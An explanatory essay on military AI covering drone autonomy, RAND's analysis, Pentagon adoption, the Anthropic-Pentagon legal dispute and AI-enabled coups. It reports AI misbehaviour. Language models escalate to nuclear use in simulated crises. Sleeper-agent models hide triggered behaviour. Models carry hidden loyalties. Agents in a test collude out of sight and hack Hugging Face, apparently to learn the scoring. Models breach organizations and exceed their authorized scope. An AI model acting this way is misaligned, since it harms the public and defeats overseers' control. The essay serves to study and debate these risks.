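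Ukraine counters Russian jamming with "pixel-lock". The operator flies the drone toward a target, such as a tank, and marks it in the camera picture before the drone comes within jamming range. A small AI model on the drone then takes over. In each new video frame, it scores the places where the tank might be, picks the most likely one and steers toward it. Grossman and Goldman say more expensive weapons have had this ability since the 1970s. The American company Auterion and the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone have teamed up to mass-produce drones with pixel-lock.

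Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. That would cut the average number of drones Ukraine needs for each hit from 5–10 to fewer than two. These figures probably vary a lot with the target and the weather.

Russia found another way to avoid jamming, and it requires no AI. In 2024 its forces began using drones that unwind a thin fiber-optic cable behind them, so there is no radio link to jam, and Ukraine soon did the same. Russia also has autonomous drones. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described one, the V2U, which can search for targets by itself using a Chinese-made computer with an American Nvidia chip.

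This quick copying helps explain why better drones haven't given either side a decisive victory. Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, although both armies were using more autonomous drones than before. Drones have made it extremely dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for a large attack, which has probably helped the smaller Ukrainian army hold its ground. So drones may well have changed the outcome of the war so far, but AI explains only part of this effect because so many of the drones had human pilots.

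### Who gains most from AI

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and other RAND colleagues, 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. A richer country has no automatic advantage in any of them.

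AI helps quantity because a drone that flies itself doesn't need a trained pilot. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the RAND report in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 superior aircraft. The calculation uses a model dating from the First World War, the work of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If every weapon can fire at every enemy, a side's fighting strength is

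*q* × *n*²

where *n* is the number of its weapons and *q* is the effectiveness of each one. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets. The drones have 950² = 902,500 units of strength if each has an effectiveness of 1. The aircraft have 300² = 90,000 times their own effectiveness, so they win only if each is worth more than about ten drones. By the same formula, a weapon that costs twice as much must be four times as effective to be worth buying.

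Numbers matter much less if weapons can fight only one at a time, as when the drones arrive in a thin stream. Strength is then *q* × *n*, and an aircraft has to be worth only a little more than three drones.

| Each aircraft is worth | If everyone can fire at everyone | If they fight one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | Drones win, with 850 left | Drones win, with 350 left |
| 5 drones | Drones win, with about 673 left | Aircraft win, with 110 left |
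| 12 drones | Aircraft win, with about 122 left | Aircraft win, with about 221 left |

Distance matters for the same reason. Many small drones couldn't reach a battle in the Pacific, and those that could would cost more. Rich countries can also buy cheap weapons. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues think large numbers of expendable drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces (*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, 2026). But quantity favors the country that can manufacture the most, which in a war between the United States and China might well be China.

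AI helps a country find targets if the country has many satellites and other sensors, which usually favors the richer side. Hiding targets can be much cheaper than finding them. Suppose the enemy in the earlier example sets out 1,000 decoys, and the model mistakes half of them for launchers. The target list grows from 189 entries to 689, but it still contains only 90 real launchers. An attacker that fired one missile at every entry would use almost eight missiles for each launcher it hit. The RAND researchers imagine using AI to create this kind of confusion on purpose, with what they call "fog of war machines". A poorer country could gain a great deal from them, especially against an enemy short of missiles.

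AI's effect on command is harder to judge. A general could use AI to direct every unit from a single headquarters, but large headquarters are easy targets. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes, and proposes replacing large staffs with smaller ones that use AI. The RAND study recommends "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal and junior officers decide how to reach it.

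That system suits an army, rich or poor, that trains its junior officers well and trusts them. Central command can still work against a weaker enemy. American commanders could direct the war on Iran from Florida, out of reach of Iranian missiles, but they might not be as safe there in a war with China.

Cyberattackers don't always need the best model. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialized models found some of the same serious software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. An army that relies more on AI also has more to defend. Grossman and Goldman warn that an enemy can attack every stage of a military AI system, from its training data to the drone it steers.

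The RAND study concludes that the American military should use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. None of these obviously requires the world's best model. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that American superiority may erode during a long war if rivals produce autonomous weapons and countermeasures faster. It recommends judging weapons by their cost per effect, and a very expensive aircraft could do badly on that measure.

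### Getting AI into use

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, not on the technology. He compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person who has a feast on the table but whose "jaw is wired shut". Another expert they interviewed thought that leaders already had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it, which they would get only by using AI themselves.

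Grossman and Goldman give an example from the Second World War that supports Danzig. The British used a rule called the Tizzy angle to set a fighter's course toward a German bomber. When they knew the bomber's altitude, the rule raised the rate of successful interceptions to about 90 percent. It was simple enough to work out by hand, and the British benefited from it because they had built a system of radar stations, control rooms and trained pilots around it. This is better evidence than the Iran campaign that analysis changed an outcome, since Britain's survival in 1940 depended partly on intercepting bombers.

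Modern military AI projects often fail before anyone can use them in battle. Grossman and Goldman list bad data, too little computing power, inaccurate models, poor training, and models that never leave the laboratory. Separate organizations within an armed force usually run the computers, build the models and deploy them, so a good model may never reach the people who need it. There is also little high-quality data for training models on warfare, whereas models learning to program can train on vast amounts of public code and easily check their answers.

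GAO's October 2026 review of the Pentagon describes some of these problems. As of February, the department reported 378 uses of AI. Its "Responsible AI" policy was meant to make these systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that soldiers would adopt them faster. The January 2026 strategy changed the emphasis, and according to GAO, responsible use now means choosing models whose makers don't restrict lawful military applications.

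The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where different parts of the military were supposed to solve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that more cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during this break.

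GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. The Russian newspaper Аргументы и факты reports that the projects include sensors that help an armored vehicle spot drones, software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together, and AI agents that advise small Marine units cut off from their commanders. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in real operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

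Monitoring can show an army that a model that worked in tests confuses trucks with launchers in winter. Without monitoring, soldiers may not find out until the model fails in battle. Ten projects can't represent all 378, and some of these were at an early stage. Finding a risk is also better than missing it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

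### Language models in simulated crises

If AI cuts decision times from days to minutes, commanders may rely on a model's advice in a crisis with a nuclear power, where a fast mistake could be much worse than a slow one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in such crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

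Each turn, the models assessed the situation, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to imitate the accidents of real wars.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down, and no model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when a known deadline was near.

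Payne's games are weak evidence about what real commanders would do. The models faced no real losses, and they may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne put them in severe crises and gave them nuclear options, which probably made nuclear use more likely. They also acted as heads of state, whereas a model used in a real crisis would more likely advise a person who could reject its suggestions. All three models are now old, and 21 games are too few to show much about how they differ.

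There was also no group of human players in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in some of the individual actions they chose.

Payne's results are more useful as a warning about testing. A model that finds targets well may still give dangerous advice about when to stop, and its advice may change under a deadline. An army could test for this before a war by running the same simulated crisis many times with and without a deadline, and by comparing officers who have the model's advice with officers who don't.

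## Who would control a dominant military AI

An officer can ignore bad advice from a language model. Soldiers and officials can refuse bad orders, and every ruler has had to allow for that. If AI took over the work of all these people, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage while fewer and fewer of its people had a say in how to use it.

The military advantage might belong to a government that voters and courts can still restrain, to a president or general who has escaped those restraints, to the company that built the AI, or to the AI itself. Who holds it would matter to the winning country's own citizens, though it might make little difference to a defeated rival.

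### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their definition of a coup includes a head of government illegally removing the limits on his own power.

A coup normally needs the help of many people. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, and within hours lawmakers had got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed the quick vote partly to the soldiers' reluctance.

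If a coup needs 20 key people and each independently has a 70 percent chance of going along, the chance that all 20 do is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1 percent. If AI could do the work of 15 of them, the plotters would need only five people, and the chance would rise to about 17 percent.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so their choices depend on what they expect other soldiers to do. A modest number of armed robots that were certain to obey might therefore lead many human soldiers to join the same side.

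No army has enough such robots today, but AI could replace office staff much sooner. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and even more informers. A government with a good language model could read everyone's messages without hiring so many people who might leak or refuse.

Davidson and his coauthors also worry about AI with hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, might train a model to behave normally in every test but to serve them when it receives a certain signal. Military robots running on that model could pass the army's inspections and later turn against the government.

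Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can be trained to hide a harmful behavior until a trigger appears in its prompt. They trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. Helping to carry out a coup would require far more judgment than inserting a flaw into a program, but a more capable model might have it.

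Testers would struggle to find a model's hidden loyalty because they don't know what signal triggers it. If the signal appears in one in a billion possible situations and they test a million at random, they have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. A disloyal model that did most of a company's AI research could also build the same loyalty into its successors, with few human researchers left to notice.

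Exclusive access to the best AI could decide a struggle for power even if nobody had tampered with the AI. A few executives or officials might have a model that was far better at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design than any available to the courts, the legislature or the press. They could use it to gain influence for a long time before they needed to break any law.

### Safeguards against a coup

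The safeguards that Davidson and his coauthors propose would restore some of the checks that human staff now provide. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power, and would have them audited for hidden loyalties. They would also share their best models with several institutions, so a legislature could have the same help as the president. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of an army's robots, a traitor at one company would control a third of them instead of all.

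Training a military AI to obey the law may not prevent a coup, because coups often happen when people disagree about what the law is. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be president, and the army's AI would have to obey one of them. Whoever wrote its instructions might have unintentionally decided which one years earlier. A leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law so that the AI would obey orders that had been illegal.

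Sharing powerful models with more institutions makes theft and misuse more likely, which is why OpenAI restricts its best hacking models. Safeguards could also be used in the power struggle they are supposed to prevent. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders might install allies to supervise AI companies, or speed up the race with China to make sure that any takeover was by someone on their side.

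History gives some reason to think the danger is small in rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that no democracy with a per capita income above Argentina's 1975 level collapsed between 1950 and 1990. But those democracies may have survived partly because a coup needed so many willing people. If so, their record is less reassuring about a future in which a coup needs far fewer.

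### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the question of who may limit a military AI reached the American courts. Anthropic had long been willing to work with the armed forces. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

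The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

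At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk to national security, a label the government had until then normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

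Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

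Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

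The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond, and that the order to contractors exceeded Hegseth's legal authority. On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation two to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

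The judges also disagreed about the technical facts. Lin found that once Claude was running on a national security system, Anthropic could not access it or enforce its terms there by technical means. Judge Gregory Katsas, of the Washington majority, wrote that because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defense system might "fail to engage". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court cited the model's past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved, and the company's theoretical ability to push updates.

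Katsas is right that a developer has power over a model through its training, and hidden loyalties would depend on the same power, but every AI company has it. A company that promised "any lawful use" and secretly trained its model to refuse certain orders would be more dangerous than one that openly announced its limits. Independent testing and multiple suppliers would protect the Pentagon better than a contract clause would.

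On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. By November 20, the court hadn't decided and there was no settlement. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

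### Should a company or the government set the limits?

Both sides said they opposed the two uses in dispute, at least for now, so they disagreed mainly about who could later change the rules. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a system will work when lives depend on it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it. If every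 supplier did this, an army might have to check a dozen companies' rules before it could act.

Anthropic answers that it never wanted a part in operational decisions, only two broad exceptions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, American agencies can often buy data on people's movements from brokers without a warrant. A person would need years to turn millions of these records into profiles of everyone who attended a protest, but an AI might do it in an afternoon.

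Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The Pentagon was surely entitled to buy from someone else, as even Lin agreed. It had a much weaker case for ordering its contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic. But a company's refusal is a poor long-term safeguard against the abuse of military AI, because its managers could change their minds or a competitor could take the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

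It would be better for Congress to settle the matter. "Any lawful use" offers little protection where Congress hasn't passed a law, even though it sounds like a limit set by elected representatives. In classified programs, the government's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, and outsiders may never learn what they decided. A statute on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would resolve Thayer's objection and make Anthropic's two exceptions largely unnecessary.

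The dispute also makes a company seem less likely than a state to become the single dominant actor. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the government found the company hard to replace. It used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and wanted Mythos for its cyber work. On November 19, Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company with an even larger technical lead might be harder to pressure.

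### Losing control of the system

A leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that such a leader couldn't easily use people to monitor the AI, so an AI with its own aims could take power for itself.

Katzke and Futerman warn that the same danger exists without a coup. An AI able to defeat foreign armies would already be inside its owner's defenses, with access to passwords, computers and perhaps weapons that a foreign enemy would have to fight for.

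Even a small failure rate could add up. If an army ran 1,000 AI agents that each did 100 tasks a day, and they stayed within their orders on 99.99 percent of tasks, it would still see about ten violations a day. Most might be trivial, but a commander couldn't predict which one would involve a missile.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a real failure of this kind. METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a hacking test had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

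On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents show that large numbers of AI agents can go beyond their instructions, and that a leading developer may take days to understand what happened. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, the victim might have retaliated by then. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power. METR thought the main purpose of the Hugging Face attack was to find out how the test's scoring worked. They also don't show whether AI could keep control of a network once its owner was trying to shut it down.

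OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that testing can reveal the problem before release and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of it. But it doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the problem, and by December AISI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A government that thought it was losing a war might have deployed GPT-6.1 anyway.

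### Rules for developers and armed forces

The main American rules bind different people, and some are much easier to change than others.

| Rule | Who follows it | What it asks for | Who can change or leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The armed forces | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The Pentagon |
| "Any lawful use" contract term (January 2026) | Companies selling AI to the Pentagon | No limits on use beyond the law | The secretary of war |
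| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large AI developers | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | The state legislature |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Six technology companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any company that signed it |

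Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment, which may mean deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and letting it choose its targets. It doesn't require a human to approve every strike, although people often describe it that way. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive could therefore allow weapons that Anthropic's second exception might rule out.

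The two state laws deal mostly with what developers must plan for and disclose. California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from the catastrophic risks it covers, so it would do little to restrain military uses that federal law allows.

Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies voluntarily accept outside audits, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic signed it four days after the Washington court upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk. Auditors might catch a careless company, and perhaps a hidden loyalty if they knew how to look for one. The accord puts no comparable check on the government that uses the models.

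The law of war applies to weapons that use AI, like any others, and commanders remain responsible for what they order. American soldiers must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful, such as one to shoot prisoners or fire on peaceful protesters. Directive 3000.09 requires the people who use autonomous weapons to follow the law, but it doesn't require the weapons to refuse unlawful orders.
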